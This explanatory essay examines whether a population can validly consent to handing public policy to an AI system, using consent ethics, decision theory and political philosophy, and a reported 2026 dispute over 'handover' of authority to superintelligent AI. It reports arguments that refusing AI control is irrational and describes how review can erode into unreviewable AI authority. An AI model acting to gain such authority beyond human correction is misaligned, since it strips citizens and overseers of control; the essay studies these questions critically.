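# Consent to AI-administered policy when every alternative looks worse

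## What does it mean for a population to consent to policy run by AI?

In AI-administered policy, an AI system designs public policy or makes the day-to-day decisions under it, and people at most review its work. Governments already use AI for parts of this work. Consent becomes a pressing question when someone proposes giving an AI system whole areas of government, the benefits are so large that refusing looks foolish, and the handover may be hard to reverse. Both medical ethics and political philosophy bear on such a proposal. Medical ethics has a detailed account of what makes an individual patient's agreement to treatment valid, while political philosophers have argued for centuries, with less agreement, about whether citizens consent to their governments at all.

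In an invented example, a developer offers a country of ten million people an AI system to run its health, tax and transport budgets. Forecasters expect an average gain of 2,000 a year per person in the local currency. The old ministries would close within five years, though parliament would keep the legal power to overrule the system. The government asks the population whether it accepts.

Nothing on this scale exists, but the Dutch government has announced a similar plan. According to The Straits Times' *Can AI replace government jobs?* (2026), it plans to cut 25,000 civil servants, roughly 15% of the total, in an AI-led overhaul, and expects to save €3.5 billion a year from 2035. That is around €200 per inhabitant a year, about a tenth of the invented offer.

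### Consent as a permission

When a person validly consents, she makes it permissible for someone else to do what would otherwise have wronged her. A surgeon who cuts open a patient commits an assault unless she has agreed to the operation. Philosophers and the public almost universally accept that consent has this power, as *Consent and Normativity* notes. Dougherty (2021), in *Consent*, describes the same change as the consenting person releasing someone from a duty.

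According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, one party consents to another's doing something to her "under a certain description", so her consent covers only what was described. A patient who agrees to lose her appendix has not agreed to lose her gallbladder, even if the surgeon decides during the operation that she would be better off without it. The ten million face the same problem of scope. Consent to running the transport budget may or may not cover shutting a railway line, and closing the ministries is a separate act, which a person could oppose while welcoming the rest.

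Bioethicists usually set three conditions for valid consent: competence, information and voluntariness. Take a woman whose surgeon recommends a new hip. She is competent if she can understand and weigh the decision. She cannot do this under heavy sedation, so a proxy or her own earlier written instructions would then have to settle the matter. She is informed if she knows what the operation is for, what its main risks are and what else she could do, such as physiotherapy. Telling her may not be enough, because she might not understand the explanation. Her consent is voluntary if it does not result from the wrong kind of pressure. If the surgeon says he will stop treating her arthritis unless she signs, her signature does not give him permission to operate. Dougherty (2019), in *Why does duress undermine consent?*, explains such cases by arguing that consent is invalid when it results from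 a penalty someone has attached to refusing, unless some special consideration makes it valid.

Some philosophers set further conditions for consent. A. John Simmons, in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consent* (1998), adds that the person must intend to consent and that what she consents to must be acceptable, so nobody can bind herself to become a slave.

How strictly the conditions apply depends on what is at stake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry suggests that consent needs to be more robust when an intervention is riskier, weightier or more controversial, or when the person carrying it out is less supervised. By all four measures, handing over three national budgets would require highly robust consent. But the entry also notes that hardly anyone thinks a change in traffic rules requires each citizen's consent, even when it has a large effect on accident rates.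 So it is an open question whether the surgical model should apply to public policy.

### Acquiescence, popularity and votes

If a government installs an AI system without asking the public, and nobody is protesting three years later, the public has acquiesced, which is different from consenting. The two are easily confused because silence can express consent, as when a patient sees the needle and holds out her arm. But Simmons counts silence or inaction as tacit consent only where it amounts to a real choice in a clear situation free of coercion. Someone who files her taxes with the AI system because no other tax office exists has not made such a choice.

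Popularity is also different from consent. If 80% of people tell a pollster in year three that they like the new arrangements, they are judging how things are going. The figure may drop to 50% after a bad winter in the hospitals, but this doesn't mean anyone has withdrawn permission, because answering the poll never gave it. Good performance doesn't guarantee that people will accept a system's right to rule, either. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) warns of systems that work well but remain ungovernable because the public refuses to recognise their authority.

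A vote comes closer to consent, since voters answer a question put to them. But it still turns many answers into one decision, and on Simmons's view a majority's authority over everyone else seems to depend on whether those people personally agreed to be governed by vote.

Hypothetical consent is consent that people have not given but would give under stated conditions. Defenders of the offer will be tempted to argue that no rational person could refuse it, so in effect everyone agrees. Simmons accepts a version of hypothetical consent for an unconscious casualty who would have consented to treatment had she been able. But he thinks an appeal to what fully rational people would accept is really an argument that the arrangement is a good one. That argument may succeed, but its success doesn't depend on anyone having been consulted.

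### How much authority the system would have

What the ten million would be consenting to depends on who makes the final decisions. In the mildest arrangement, the AI system advises and officials decide. The French government's assistant for public sector workers is an example. In a ten-month trial, it cut the time they spent on writing tasks by about 12% and on summarising documents by 16%, The Straits Times reports. The government says it will not accept an AI that replaces civil servants.

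A system has more authority when it makes the decisions itself and people review them and can reverse those they find wrong. Governments are starting to move this way. *Governing with agentic AI* (OECD Working Group on Agentic AI in Government, 2026) describes a shift from tools that support decisions to systems that pursue goals with more autonomy, where a person sets the goal and the boundaries but does not direct each step. Such systems can exercise considerable power well before anyone gives them final authority. *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* (Mei and Broyde, 2025) argues that algorithms that allocate welfare or determine legal status already perform acts of rule, and that communities should have the standing to "consent, contest, or refuse".

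An AI system has final authority when no person or institution can in practice reverse its decisions. A handover is a deliberate transfer of that authority to an AI system. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, November 2026) reports a dispute about handovers among the leaders of AI companies.

The line between review and final authority is easy to cross without noticing. American administrative law, which limits what Congress may delegate and expects agencies to hear the public, offers one template for serious review. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (2025) proposes that AI systems, too, should have to give reasons and respond to what people tell them. But such procedures can continue after they stop affecting decisions, and *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* counts appeals that never change an outcome as mere ceremony.

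In the invented country, parliament could gradually lose the practical ability to reject the system's health budget. In the first year, it can throw the budget out and ask the ministry to write another. By the sixth year, it still has the right to do so, but there is no ministry to write a replacement. Voters who thought they were agreeing to a system parliament could review would then have something very close to a handover, without anyone having made a further decision.

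### When one option dominates another

The claim that only a fool would refuse has a precise version. Decision theorists set out a choice as a table, with the options in rows, the circumstances that the chooser does not control in columns, and an outcome in each cell. Write u(a, s) for the value of the outcome when someone takes option a in circumstance s. Option b is dominated if there is some option a such that

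- u(a, s) ≥ u(b, s) in every circumstance s, and
- u(a, s) > u(b, s) in at least one.

A tie in some columns is therefore no obstacle. *Ranking*, a textbook chapter on decision rules, has the example of a person who likes camping and staying at home equally well, except that she hates camping in the rain. Going camping is dominated. (Some authors use a stricter definition, on which the better option has to win in every column.)

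Here is the invented offer in this form. The figures are yearly changes per person, compared with today.

| | Economy grows | Recession |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the AI system | +3,000 | +500 |
| Refuse | +500 | −1,000 |

Accepting is better by 2,500 if the economy grows and by 1,500 in a recession. If the two are equally likely, the average gain is the advertised 2,000. An option's expected value is the sum of its outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Accepting has the larger number in both columns, so it has the higher expected value whatever the probabilities are, and anyone who trusts the table can accept without predicting whether a recession is coming.

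Whether an option looks dominated depends on the forecasts, measures and list of alternatives in the table people have in front of them. To find out whether it really is dominated, a voter would have to ask about each of these.

The cells of a decision table have to include everything that matters to the person choosing, because the same outcomes can make different options dominant for people who care about different things. *Modelling Rational Agents*, a chapter from a course in decision theory, illustrates this with the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two suspects must each confess or stay silent. If both confess, they serve five years each, and if both stay silent, they serve one year each. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other serves eight years. For a prisoner who cares only about his own sentence, confessing is dominant, meaning it is better whatever his partner does. He serves five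 years instead of eight if his partner confesses, and none instead of one if his partner stays silent. If he wants their combined sentence to be short, staying silent is dominant, because the total is eight years instead of ten if his partner confesses, and two instead of eight if his partner stays silent.

The measure in the invented country is an average, so a gain of 2,000 per person could mean that nine million people gain 2,500 each and one million lose 2,500 each. A citizen may also care about things that can't be measured in money, such as whether an identifiable official has to answer for it when the health service turns her mother away.

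**Which alternatives are on the list?** Suppose the table had a third option, keeping the ministries and letting the AI system advise them, and that this would bring 3,200 in growth and 700 in recession because officials catch some of the system's mistakes. Accepting the original offer still dominates refusing it, but the new option dominates both. *Ranking* works through a similar table and words its rule as a prohibition on picking dominated options, because an option that is better than one alternative may still be worse than another. If the ballot offered only "accept" and "refuse", the voters in the example would not learn that a better option was available.

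**Are people taking forecasts for outcomes?** The numbers in the table are predictions, and both columns assume that the system works. Add the possibility of a hidden fault, there or not there whichever way the country decides, which would leave people who accepted 8,000 a year worse off than if they had refused. Refusing is no longer dominated. If the fault has probability p, and the gain is otherwise 2,000 on average, the expected advantage of accepting is

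2,000 × (1 − p) − 8,000 × p = 2,000 − 10,000p,

which falls to zero when p is one in five. Voters now need an opinion about p, which the smaller table had spared them. The Dutch forecast has met a doubt of this kind. Marieke Blom, chief economist at the bank ING, questioned whether the government would meet its targets, pointing out that earlier cuts in staff had led to more hiring afterwards.

The possibility of a fault is not enough to make refusal right, either. *Modelling Rational Agents* describes a farmer with 100 poisoned sheep and an antidote that fails about once in a thousand cases. If he considered only the worst case, he would not buy the antidote, because in that case all the sheep die whether he buys it or not.

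A forecast can also mislead when the choice affects which future comes about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass his exam or fail it, so he had better not study. He overlooks that studying makes him more likely to pass. A campaigner for the offer could make the same mistake by arguing that people will be glad of the extra 2,000 whether or not the country can still run its own budgets in ten years. Accepting the offer closes the ministries, which affects whether the country will still be able to do so.

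### The puzzle

People offered an ordinary operation give different answers. A retired person who loves walking may accept a hip replacement that takes months to recover from, while a roofer who cannot afford to miss the season may refuse it. When patients' answers fit their lives in this way, an observer has some evidence that they thought about what the surgeon proposed.

When an offer looks better on every listed measure, nearly everyone accepts it, whether or not they have studied it. If 98 in 100 people who have studied the contract would accept it, and 99 in 100 who have seen only the headline figure would too, then knowing that someone said yes is almost no help in working out which group she belongs to. As the offer looks better, the two rates move closer together, and a yes becomes weaker evidence that the person examined the measures, the forecasts or the alternatives left out.

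Voters have less reason to study a proposal for AI-run policy when every alternative looks worse. If accepting really is better in every circumstance, further study cannot change the answer, but voters need to study the proposal to learn whether that is true. A near-unanimous yes could come from a careful population that found the proposal as good as it looked, or from one that accepted a bad proposal without reading it.

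## If AI policy gives better results, why ask for consent at all?

A government that expects a near-unanimous yes, much of it from people who haven't read the proposal, could wonder why it should hold the vote. If the forecasts are right, the ten million people will be better off by an average of 2,000 a year whether or not anyone asks them. One view is that governing well gives someone the right to govern, so a vote can only delay the benefits or prevent them. People in and around the AI companies argued about a version of this view in late 2026, and philosophers have argued about its parts for much longer.

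### The handover dispute of 2026

In October 2026 Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, gave a lecture at Harvard against what he called the AI industry's "silent consensus", the belief that machines will inevitably replace humans as the driving force of society. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said that people in the industry share an intuition that this will happen, which is different from agreeing that it would be good. Ball detests the idea. He argued that if its adherents had known five or ten years ago what today's AI can do, they would have predicted far more joblessness than there is now. But he admitted that he might be wrong, and that many basic tenets of liberalism might have to go if companies run by AI began to beat human competitors. According to a note to *The Silent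 Consensus* (2026), the essay Ball adapted from the lecture, the views are his own and not necessarily OpenAI's.

The blogger Scott Alexander thinks a handover to AI could be good. His essay *Against Against Handover* describes several versions, and Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, takes him to favour the fifth, titled "God". In that version, people build a godlike AI and establish to their own satisfaction that it is fully aligned, meaning it has the goals they would want it to have. Then they let it choose a direction for itself and for humanity. Teslo doubts that anyone could establish that an AI is fully aligned, and asks where the consent of most of humanity comes in. Alexander's phrase "to our own satisfaction" leaves open who has to be satisfied. A company's engineers might be satisfied even if most of the world had never heard of the system.

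Teslo also describes a man at one of the big AI labs who said that rule by AI was not his preferred outcome. He saw no other option once superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) exists, and he thought it much better than everyone dying. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds most other plans either worse than a handover or too unstable to last, but he names a third option, which is not to build superintelligence.

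The dispute reached a wider public on 25 November, when Mills (2026) published *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*. Citing unnamed sources, Mills reported a consensus among some employees of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. According to Mills, "Amodei and others" (Dario Amodei is Anthropic's chief executive) think that refusing to hand over control becomes irrational or even unethical once AI can demonstrably cure diseases or prevent disasters better than any person. Amodei had said in February that society would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. He had also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

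Amodei denied the same day that he wanted humans to surrender their free will to AI. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports that he opposes handing government to AI but has a more mixed view of letting it complete particular tasks, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. He would slow or stop even some of these uses, to limit the disruption to jobs or to keep AI from developing its own successors without enough supervision. He rejected outright the argument that better results would justify government by AI. According to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026), he compared rule by AI with autocracy and said that faster decisions would not justify giving up self-determination. Open Magazine's *Anthropic CEO Warns Against Human Surrender to AI, Backs Democratic Governance* quotes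 him calling government by AI a "terrible idea". Earlier that month, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had used the same words about a gradual handover.

Commentators disagreed about whether to believe the denial. Mowshowitz finds that it matches Amodei's other public statements, as far as he knows them. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks it is reasonable to infer support for a handover from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that Amodei did not address his earlier remarks. The February remark fits his distinction if he was thinking of tasks such as driving. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, which Mills also cites, he describes one possible economy in which AI systems distribute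 resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in humans. He didn't recommend it, but the passage is harder to reconcile with his distinction because deciding who gets what is a large part of governing.

Lovely (2026) argues in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* that a democratic process for such an important technology would begin by asking people whether to build it. Anthropic and a partner organisation once asked around 1,000 Americans to help revise Claude's constitution, the document that sets out how the model should behave. Lovely points out that nobody asked them whether the model should exist, and that Anthropic decides what to do with their answers.

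Amodei's distinction doesn't settle what to do about the invented offer, because running a health budget can mean either completing a task or governing. The system is completing a task if parliament decides which patients to treat and the system works out how many nurses each hospital needs, but it is governing if it chooses the patients itself.

### Authority as a service

One defence of handing policy over to AI treats the state as a provider of services. On this view, a government need not ask its citizens before replacing its officials if the service improves, just as a water company doesn't ask its customers before replacing its pumps. Joseph Raz developed the idea of authority as a service most carefully, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), though he was writing about human institutions.

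According to Raz, the normal way to show that someone has authority over you is to show that you would comply better with the reasons you already have by following their directives than by working things out for yourself. Suppose a shopkeeper ought to pay her fair share towards the hospitals. When she works out the sum herself, she is off by 20% on average, while the tax office is off by 5%. She will come closer to her fair share if she pays what the office demands, so the office has authority over her in this matter, even if she never agreed to it. Raz adds that she should replace her own calculation with the office's demand. If she overrules the office whenever their figures differ, she will again be off by 20% on average.

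Raz sets limits that make greater accuracy a much weaker argument for the offer than it looks. Without those limits, an AI system that was off by only 1% would seem to have a stronger claim than the tax office, and again nobody would have to ask the shopkeeper.

The directives have to help people comply with reasons that apply to *them*, and an average gain of 2,000 doesn't show that they do. If a million people lose 2,500 each, they may still have good reason to accept the loss for the sake of the other nine million, but that needs its own argument.

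On Raz's account, authority can also vary by person and subject. His example is an expert pharmacologist, who may not be subject to the government's authority on drug safety because she would do no better by deferring to it. A system that outperformed the old ministries overall could therefore have authority on hospital staffing over most citizens but not over a few specialists, and no authority over anyone on railway safety if it handled that badly. The offer asks for a single answer covering all these cases.

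In *The Problem of Authority* (2006), Raz further restricts authority to matters where getting the right answer is more important than deciding for oneself. An algorithm might choose better husbands than people do, but most people would still want to choose their own. In *Spitting in the Face of Glaude* (2026), Zhou describes a friend who prompted Claude for a couple of days and got a speedrun world record in a video game he had never run. He didn't learn to speedrun the game himself, which may or may not matter to him. According to 凤凰网's *阿莫迪否认主张把自由意志交给AI* (2026), a Chinese account of a post by Amodei, he also says that people may want to keep doing some things AI does better, so that they still understand and control what is important to them.

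People disagree about whether making a country's laws is more like choosing a husband, where it matters who decides, or calculating a tax bill, where only the result matters. If a country stops voting on hospital budgets, each voter gives up very little personal control, because a single vote almost never decides an election, but voters as a group give up all their control over those budgets. Someone who values deciding with others will see that as a loss, even if her own vote had almost no influence.

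Raz also thinks people must be able to find out whether an authority is legitimate, since otherwise they cannot use it to act better. This also restricts Alexander's proposal, because the AI would have to be reliable and the people under it would need some way of knowing that it was.

Other philosophers think Raz leaves something out even where his conditions hold. Darwall argues in *Authority and Reasons* (2010) that doing better by following someone's instructions does not give that person standing to demand obedience. A saver may do best to treat her financial adviser's instructions as final. If she ignores them and buys a boat, she has been foolish but has not wronged him. Hershovitz objects in *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority* (2003) that a democratic government's legitimacy depends partly on how it makes decisions, while Raz's test covers only results. If Darwall is right,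 people would have strong reasons to take the advice of an AI system with an excellent record, but the system, like the adviser, would have no right to make them take it.

### The consent people would have given

A defender of the offer could try to base it on consent without holding a vote. The judge and legal scholar Richard Posner tried this in *The Ethical and Political Basis of the Efficiency Norm in Common Law Adjudication* (1980), where he defended what economists call Kaldor-Hicks efficiency. A change is efficient in this sense if the winners gain enough to compensate the losers in full, whether or not they do so. The invented offer meets this test. Nine million people gain 22.5 billion in total and one million lose 2.5 billion, so the winners could repay every loser and keep 20 billion.

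Posner argues that people who lose under a policy have in many cases consented to the loss, in effect, before they knew how things would turn out. Someone who buys a lottery ticket and loses, for example, has consented to the loss. He extends this to the law on car accidents. Under a negligence rule, an injured person collects damages only if the driver was careless, while under strict liability the driver pays either way. Posner argues that if negligence makes insurance cheaper for everyone who drives, drivers would have chosen it in advance, and so have implicitly consented to it even when a careful driver injures them and owes them nothing.

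The same reasoning applies to the offer. Before anyone knows who will lose, each citizen has a 90% chance of gaining 2,500 and a 10% chance of losing the same amount, for an expected gain of 0.9 × 2,500 − 0.1 × 2,500 = 2,000. Nearly everyone would take that bet, so on Posner's view the million losers consented too.

Ronald Dworkin replied in *Why Efficiency?* (1980) that even if people would have agreed to something if asked, that is no reason in itself to hold them to it. He had earlier made the same point against contract theories of justice in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), where he wrote that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all". In his example, a man doesn't know on Monday what his painting is worth and would have sold it for $100. On Tuesday he learns that it is valuable. Nobody can make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday just because he would have agreed to on Monday.

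Dworkin's example also shows that whether someone would consent depends on when they are asked. A villager whose only railway line the system is about to close would have accepted the policy before she knew which lines were at risk, but she would refuse it now. To conclude that she consented, Posner has to choose the earlier moment, and her agreement can't justify that choice because she never gave any. He could say that it is fair to judge a policy as people would before knowing whom it will harm. He may well be right, but he would then be defending the policy on grounds of fairness rather than consent.

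Posner has a practical point. Courts often fill a gap in a contract by asking what the parties would have agreed to, because asking everyone affected would cost too much. But this works only where there is a contract, and the invented government has no earlier agreement to interpret. It can also ask the population directly for the cost of a referendum.

### Being right and being in charge

In *Democratic Authority* (2008), David Estlund grants that some people know better than others how to govern, but he denies that this settles who should govern. He suggests answering someone who claims power because of their expertise with "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He calls inferring authority from expertise the expert/boss fallacy.

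Estlund thinks a claim to rule needs a justification acceptable from every reasonable point of view, and that rule by experts usually fails this test. If a country gave extra votes to the educated, reasonable people could suspect that the educated shared some bias that outweighed their learning, even if nobody could say what it was. A similar suspicion applies to an AI system that runs health, tax and transport. A single model could make the same mistake in all three areas, whereas three ministries with different staff tend to make different mistakes.

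A long record might answer some of these suspicions. If twenty small countries had used the system for thirty years with good results, a citizen who still suspected a hidden bias would have to explain why it had never shown up. So Estlund's objection gets weaker as evidence accumulates, at least where people agree on what counts as a good result. He also gives results some weight himself, since he thinks democracy has authority partly because it tends to make better decisions than a random choice would.

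Voters also exercise power over people who never agreed to it, and Jason Brennan argues in *The Right to a Competent Electorate* (2011) that incompetent voters have no right to do so. A defender of the AI system could therefore ask what entitles the electorate to rule. But Brennan is careful to claim only that incompetence disqualifies people from ruling, not that competence entitles them to rule. Similarly, a court's finding that a guardian is unfit doesn't entitle a more intelligent stranger to take the child.

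### When refusing would be wrong

Estlund's other idea, normative consent, is more useful to a defender of the offer. He developed it to explain how people can be under an authority they never accepted. He suggests that a refusal can lack force if it would be wrong to refuse, much as consent lacks force if someone obtained it by threats. On this view, A has authority over B in some matter if B, given the chance to consent to that authority, would have acted wrongly by refusing.

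In Estlund's example, a plane has crashed, people are hurt, and a flight attendant tells an uninjured passenger to do as she says. The passenger refuses. Estlund thinks he is under her authority anyway, because it was morally wrong of him to refuse it. Dworkin's objection to Posner doesn't apply to this argument, since Estlund isn't predicting what the passenger would have agreed to. The passenger would have the same duty even if he were so selfish that he would never have agreed.

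When an AI system's offer looks too good to refuse, its better results are the strongest argument for doing without consent. Suppose the system would prevent 4,000 hospital deaths a year. The larger that number, the easier it is to believe that a voter who says no is wronging the people who will die. If she is, then her refusal doesn't bind the government, which could have installed the system without asking her. Asking would be a formality, since the system would have authority whether or not she agreed.

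The argument depends on inferring that a refusal is morally wrong because it is irrational. Mills reports the two charges together ("irrational — or even unethical"), but many irrational refusals are not wrong. A woman who turns down a hip replacement that would plainly do her good may be making a foolish decision, but her surgeon is still not allowed to operate. Harm to other people might make the voter's refusal wrong, so the deaths are relevant, but the extra 2,000 a year she would receive herself is not.

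Even then, she may be obliged to accept only the AI system's help, not its authority. The injured passengers need someone to give orders at once, for a few hours, about one thing. If the AI system could prevent 3,500 of the 4,000 deaths by advising doctors while the ministries stayed open, then refusing it final authority would lead to 500 deaths a year, not 4,000. That is still a heavy loss, but a voter could weigh it against the danger of closing the ministries for good. Reasonable people would disagree about which is worse, so it is hard to say that voting no is simply wrong.

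It is also unclear whether the wrongness of refusing depends on the facts or on what people have reason to believe. If it depends on what they have reason to believe, a developer could acquire authority by publishing a persuasive but mistaken forecast, because refusing would look wrong to anyone who read it. If it depends on the facts, a population could be unable to tell whether it is under the system's authority.

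Daniel Koltonski's *Normative Consent and Authority* (2013) argues that the principle is incoherent. Estlund asks what the passenger ought to do when he isn't yet under the attendant's authority and can accept or refuse it. But by Estlund's own rule, anyone who would be wrong to refuse the authority is already under it, so the situation meant to explain the authority could never occur. A simpler worry is that normative consent may be unnecessary. The passenger has a duty to help the injured, and he should follow the attendant's orders because that is the best way to help. It isn't clear what we add to that explanation by saying he had no right to refuse.

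Wrongful refusals also still count in many ordinary cases. A man who promised his brother a kidney and backs out for a trivial reason may be behaving badly, but no surgeon may take the kidney. Estlund can answer that he is explaining duties to obey, and that permission to use force is a separate matter. This answer protects his account of the passenger but makes it less useful to the AI system's defenders, because a government that taxes people and closes railway lines needs the right to enforce its decisions as well as the right to make them.

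### Rulers far abler than the ruled

All these philosophers had human rulers in mind, and the best human official is only somewhat better at the job than the worst. A large enough difference in ability might change the answer, since parents govern small children without their consent.

But the comparison with children depends on abilities that children lack, and adults don't lose those abilities when something more capable arrives. A competent patient may refuse an operation, and she would keep that right even if surgeons became ten times as knowledgeable. That might change if policy became too complicated for any adult to weigh. Castro reports that the historian Yuval Noah Harari fears something like this, with people no longer understanding finance, politics or science. They would then be less able to refuse well, and for the same reason less able to consent.

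Robert Sparrow's *Friendly AI will still be our master* (2024) argues that a benevolent superintelligence would make people unfree even if it always treated them well. He draws on the republican tradition in political philosophy, which holds that a slave with a kind owner is still a slave, because the owner could change his mind and the slave couldn't stop him. According to Mills, Elon Musk has said that after superintelligence humans will be "like pet Labradors". A Labrador may have an excellent life, but it has no say in whether the family keeps it. Better results don't answer Sparrow's objection, which is about who holds the power. The objection applies in full only if people cannot take the power back, so it counts against giving AI final authority, but much less against using a system that parliament can replace.

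The opposite fear is that humans in charge would entrench their own mistakes. An essay published by Forethought argues that if people hand off to AI, they should choose systems that reflect on moral questions and act on their conclusions, even where these differ substantially from current practice. Its author worries that AI could lock in the moral beliefs of the twenty-first century. The author treats whether to hand off at all as a separate question, so someone who opposes a handover could still accept the advice.

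The worry that present moral views are mistaken is serious, because most past societies were confident about practices that people now find monstrous. But it makes the problem of consent harder. The value of an AI that corrected those views would lie in reaching conclusions that voters haven't reached, so they could not say what they were consenting to. Raz's test also gives an odd result here. An AI that understood morality much better than anyone alive could pass the test by helping people comply better with the reasons they really have, even if every one of them objected. People who rejected its conclusions would have no obvious way of finding out that it had passed.

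### Safer driving and government

Defenders of a handover to AI often start with self-driving cars. According to Mills, they say that once statistics show automated cars are safer, it is logical for people to drive far less, or not at all. Suppose human drivers kill 500 people a year in the invented country and automated cars would kill 100.

Every argument for putting results before consent is strongest in this case. Drivers already have a strong reason not to kill anyone, and they would comply with it better by letting the car steer, which meets Raz's requirement. They can check this against the accident figures. Some people love driving, but few would say that steering for themselves is worth 400 deaths a year. Because those who die include pedestrians and other people's children, insisting on driving may be wrong as well as stubborn. A parliament could reasonably require automated cars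 on public roads without each driver's consent, much as it now sets speed limits.

In this story, parliament still makes the rule. The AI steers, and its safety record gives legislators a reason to require its use, but that record doesn't entitle the AI to impose the requirement itself.

Choosing a speed for automated cars raises the question of who should govern. Suppose that slowing the cars by a fifth would save another 40 lives a year and add ten minutes to everyone's journey to work. Even if the system forecasts both numbers perfectly, people who accept the forecast will still disagree about whether to slow down. Whoever decides is weighing some people's time against other people's lives. Driving or forecasting better doesn't show that the system should make that decision.

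An AI system that schedules operating theatres so that more patients get the same treatment sooner has a good claim to the job on its results alone. But most of a health budget involves trade-offs between patients. When the system moves money from hip replacements to cancer drugs, some patients gain and others lose, and its defenders cannot claim better results until someone with the right to do so has decided how to weigh those gains and losses.

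## Is a choice voluntary when every alternative looks worse?

If the government does ask, people's agreement counts as consent only if it is voluntary. Someone who says "I had no choice" usually had one, but the alternative was terrible. A patient might say it about an amputation, and a bank manager about opening the safe at gunpoint. Most people think the patient consented and the manager didn't. Philosophers disagree about what separates the two cases, and their answers lead to different conclusions about whether a population consents when it accepts AI-administered policy because refusing looks worse.

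### Two cities

The political philosopher Serena Olsaretti distinguishes being free from acting voluntarily. In *Liberty, Desert and the Market* (2004), she imagines the residents of two cities. Daisy's city lies in the middle of a desert. She wants to leave and nobody would stop her, but she would die on the way, so she stays. Olsaretti concludes that Daisy is free to leave but stays non-voluntarily. Wendy's city is surrounded by an impenetrable wire fence, so Olsaretti considers her not free to leave. But Wendy stays voluntarily, in Olsaretti's view, because she is content there and the fence isn't why she stays.

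On Olsaretti's definition, a choice is non-voluntary if the person makes it because she believes her alternatives are unacceptable. The standard of acceptability is objective. *Should Libertarians Reject the Free Market?* (Bornschein, 2022) reports Olsaretti's example of an unacceptable alternative, which is one that would leave a person without basic needs such as food or shelter. Because the definition depends on the person's reason for choosing, a man who would starve without his job still does it voluntarily if he would keep it even with a decent alternative.

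Colburn (2008), in *The Concept of Voluntariness*, uses two bank managers to show that beliefs can also affect whether a choice is voluntary. A robber points a gun at Hilda, who opens the safe because she expects to die otherwise. The gun is empty, so she could have refused, but she still acts non-voluntarily. Grace has heard Hilda's story and assumes the gun is empty again. She opens the safe anyway because she dislikes her employers. This time the gun is loaded, but Grace acts voluntarily because fear of death isn't her reason.

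An attractive offer can't make consent non-voluntary on this account. Colburn judges each alternative on its own merits, so an option doesn't become unacceptable just because it would be irrational to choose it over a much better one. In the invented country, refusing the AI system would leave people at most 1,000 a year poorer than today. Most people could live with that loss, even if the developer raised the advertised gain from 2,000 to 20,000.

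The answer may differ for people who are ill. If the system would prevent 4,000 hospital deaths a year, refusing it raises the average resident's risk of dying each year by 1 in 2,500. A healthy voter would probably find that risk acceptable, especially if the country could reconsider next year, so her yes vote would be voluntary. Someone waiting for a heart operation might face a far greater risk and vote yes because she feels she has to, which would put her in Daisy's position.

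A healthy voter might also accept the system only because she couldn't bear to let 4,000 other people die. Colburn would call her choice voluntary. He thinks a choice can be made non-voluntary only by the need to avoid serious harm to the chooser, or to people whose welfare she treats as her own, because otherwise a swimmer who rescues a drowning baby would be acting non-voluntarily and would deserve no praise. Olsaretti replied that the moral character of the options should matter too, according to an excerpt in Diversity Reading List's *The Will*. Colburn's position seems more plausible for the voter, who has thought about what she owes to strangers and acted on her conclusion.

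### Enough options to run a life

In *The Morality of Freedom*, Raz says that an autonomous person needs an adequate range of options, which requires more than one acceptable alternative. He gives two examples of people who lack this range. A man trapped in a pit has enough food, but he has only trivial choices, such as whether to eat now or later. A woman shares a small island with a fierce animal that hunts her constantly, so every decision she makes is about staying alive.

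The ten million are in neither position when they vote. Their situation might later become more like that of the man in the pit, if the system ran everything important and left them only trivial choices, such as the colour of the buses. In a related argument about migrants, Ottonelli and Torresi (2023) claim that whether someone enters a condition voluntarily depends partly on whether she will be able to leave it later. But Raz is describing what makes a whole life autonomous. His account doesn't settle whether a single act of consent is valid, because someone with very few options can still give or withhold permission for one particular thing.

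### The surgery objection

A surgeon tells a patient with gangrene that she will probably die unless he amputates her leg, and she signs the consent form. She signs only because the alternative is unacceptable, so her choice is non-voluntary by Olsaretti's definition. Yet hardly anyone would accuse the surgeon of assault. According to Gauthier's *Just Bargains*, the philosopher Alan Wertheimer used this case to argue that bad circumstances don't invalidate consent. If valid consent required voluntariness in Olsaretti's sense, patients couldn't validly consent to the operations they most need.

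Colburn's version has the same difficulty, because death is a serious harm to the patient. In *Trying the Free Market. Part II. Unacceptable*, de Jasay objects that, in Olsaretti's scheme, a person can be forced to do something without anyone forcing them.

Swift, in *Desperation May Affect Autonomy but Not Informed Consent*, accepts that such choices are non-voluntary but denies that this invalidates the consent. She writes about people with severe depression who have tried every standard treatment and are offered a place in a trial of implanted brain electrodes. Their decision may be competent, well informed and free, yet non-voluntary because they can't accept going on as they are. Swift doubts that a longer consent form would make them less desperate, and would rather have an ethics committee check that the trial offers them a fair balance of risks and benefits.

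Bornschein reports Olsaretti's own reply. A traveller lost in the desert meets someone who knows the way out and lets him follow. The traveller has no acceptable alternative, but nobody has treated him unjustly. If the guide demands ten years' work at subsistence wages in return, Olsaretti thinks there is an injustice, because the guide has deliberately and avoidably helped to force the traveller's choice. Bornschein doubts this, since the desert, not the guide, leaves the traveller without alternatives. But the guide did choose the terms. Similarly, a developer who could supply the AI system without closing the ministries, but insists on closing them, is using people's need for better hospitals to obtain something else.

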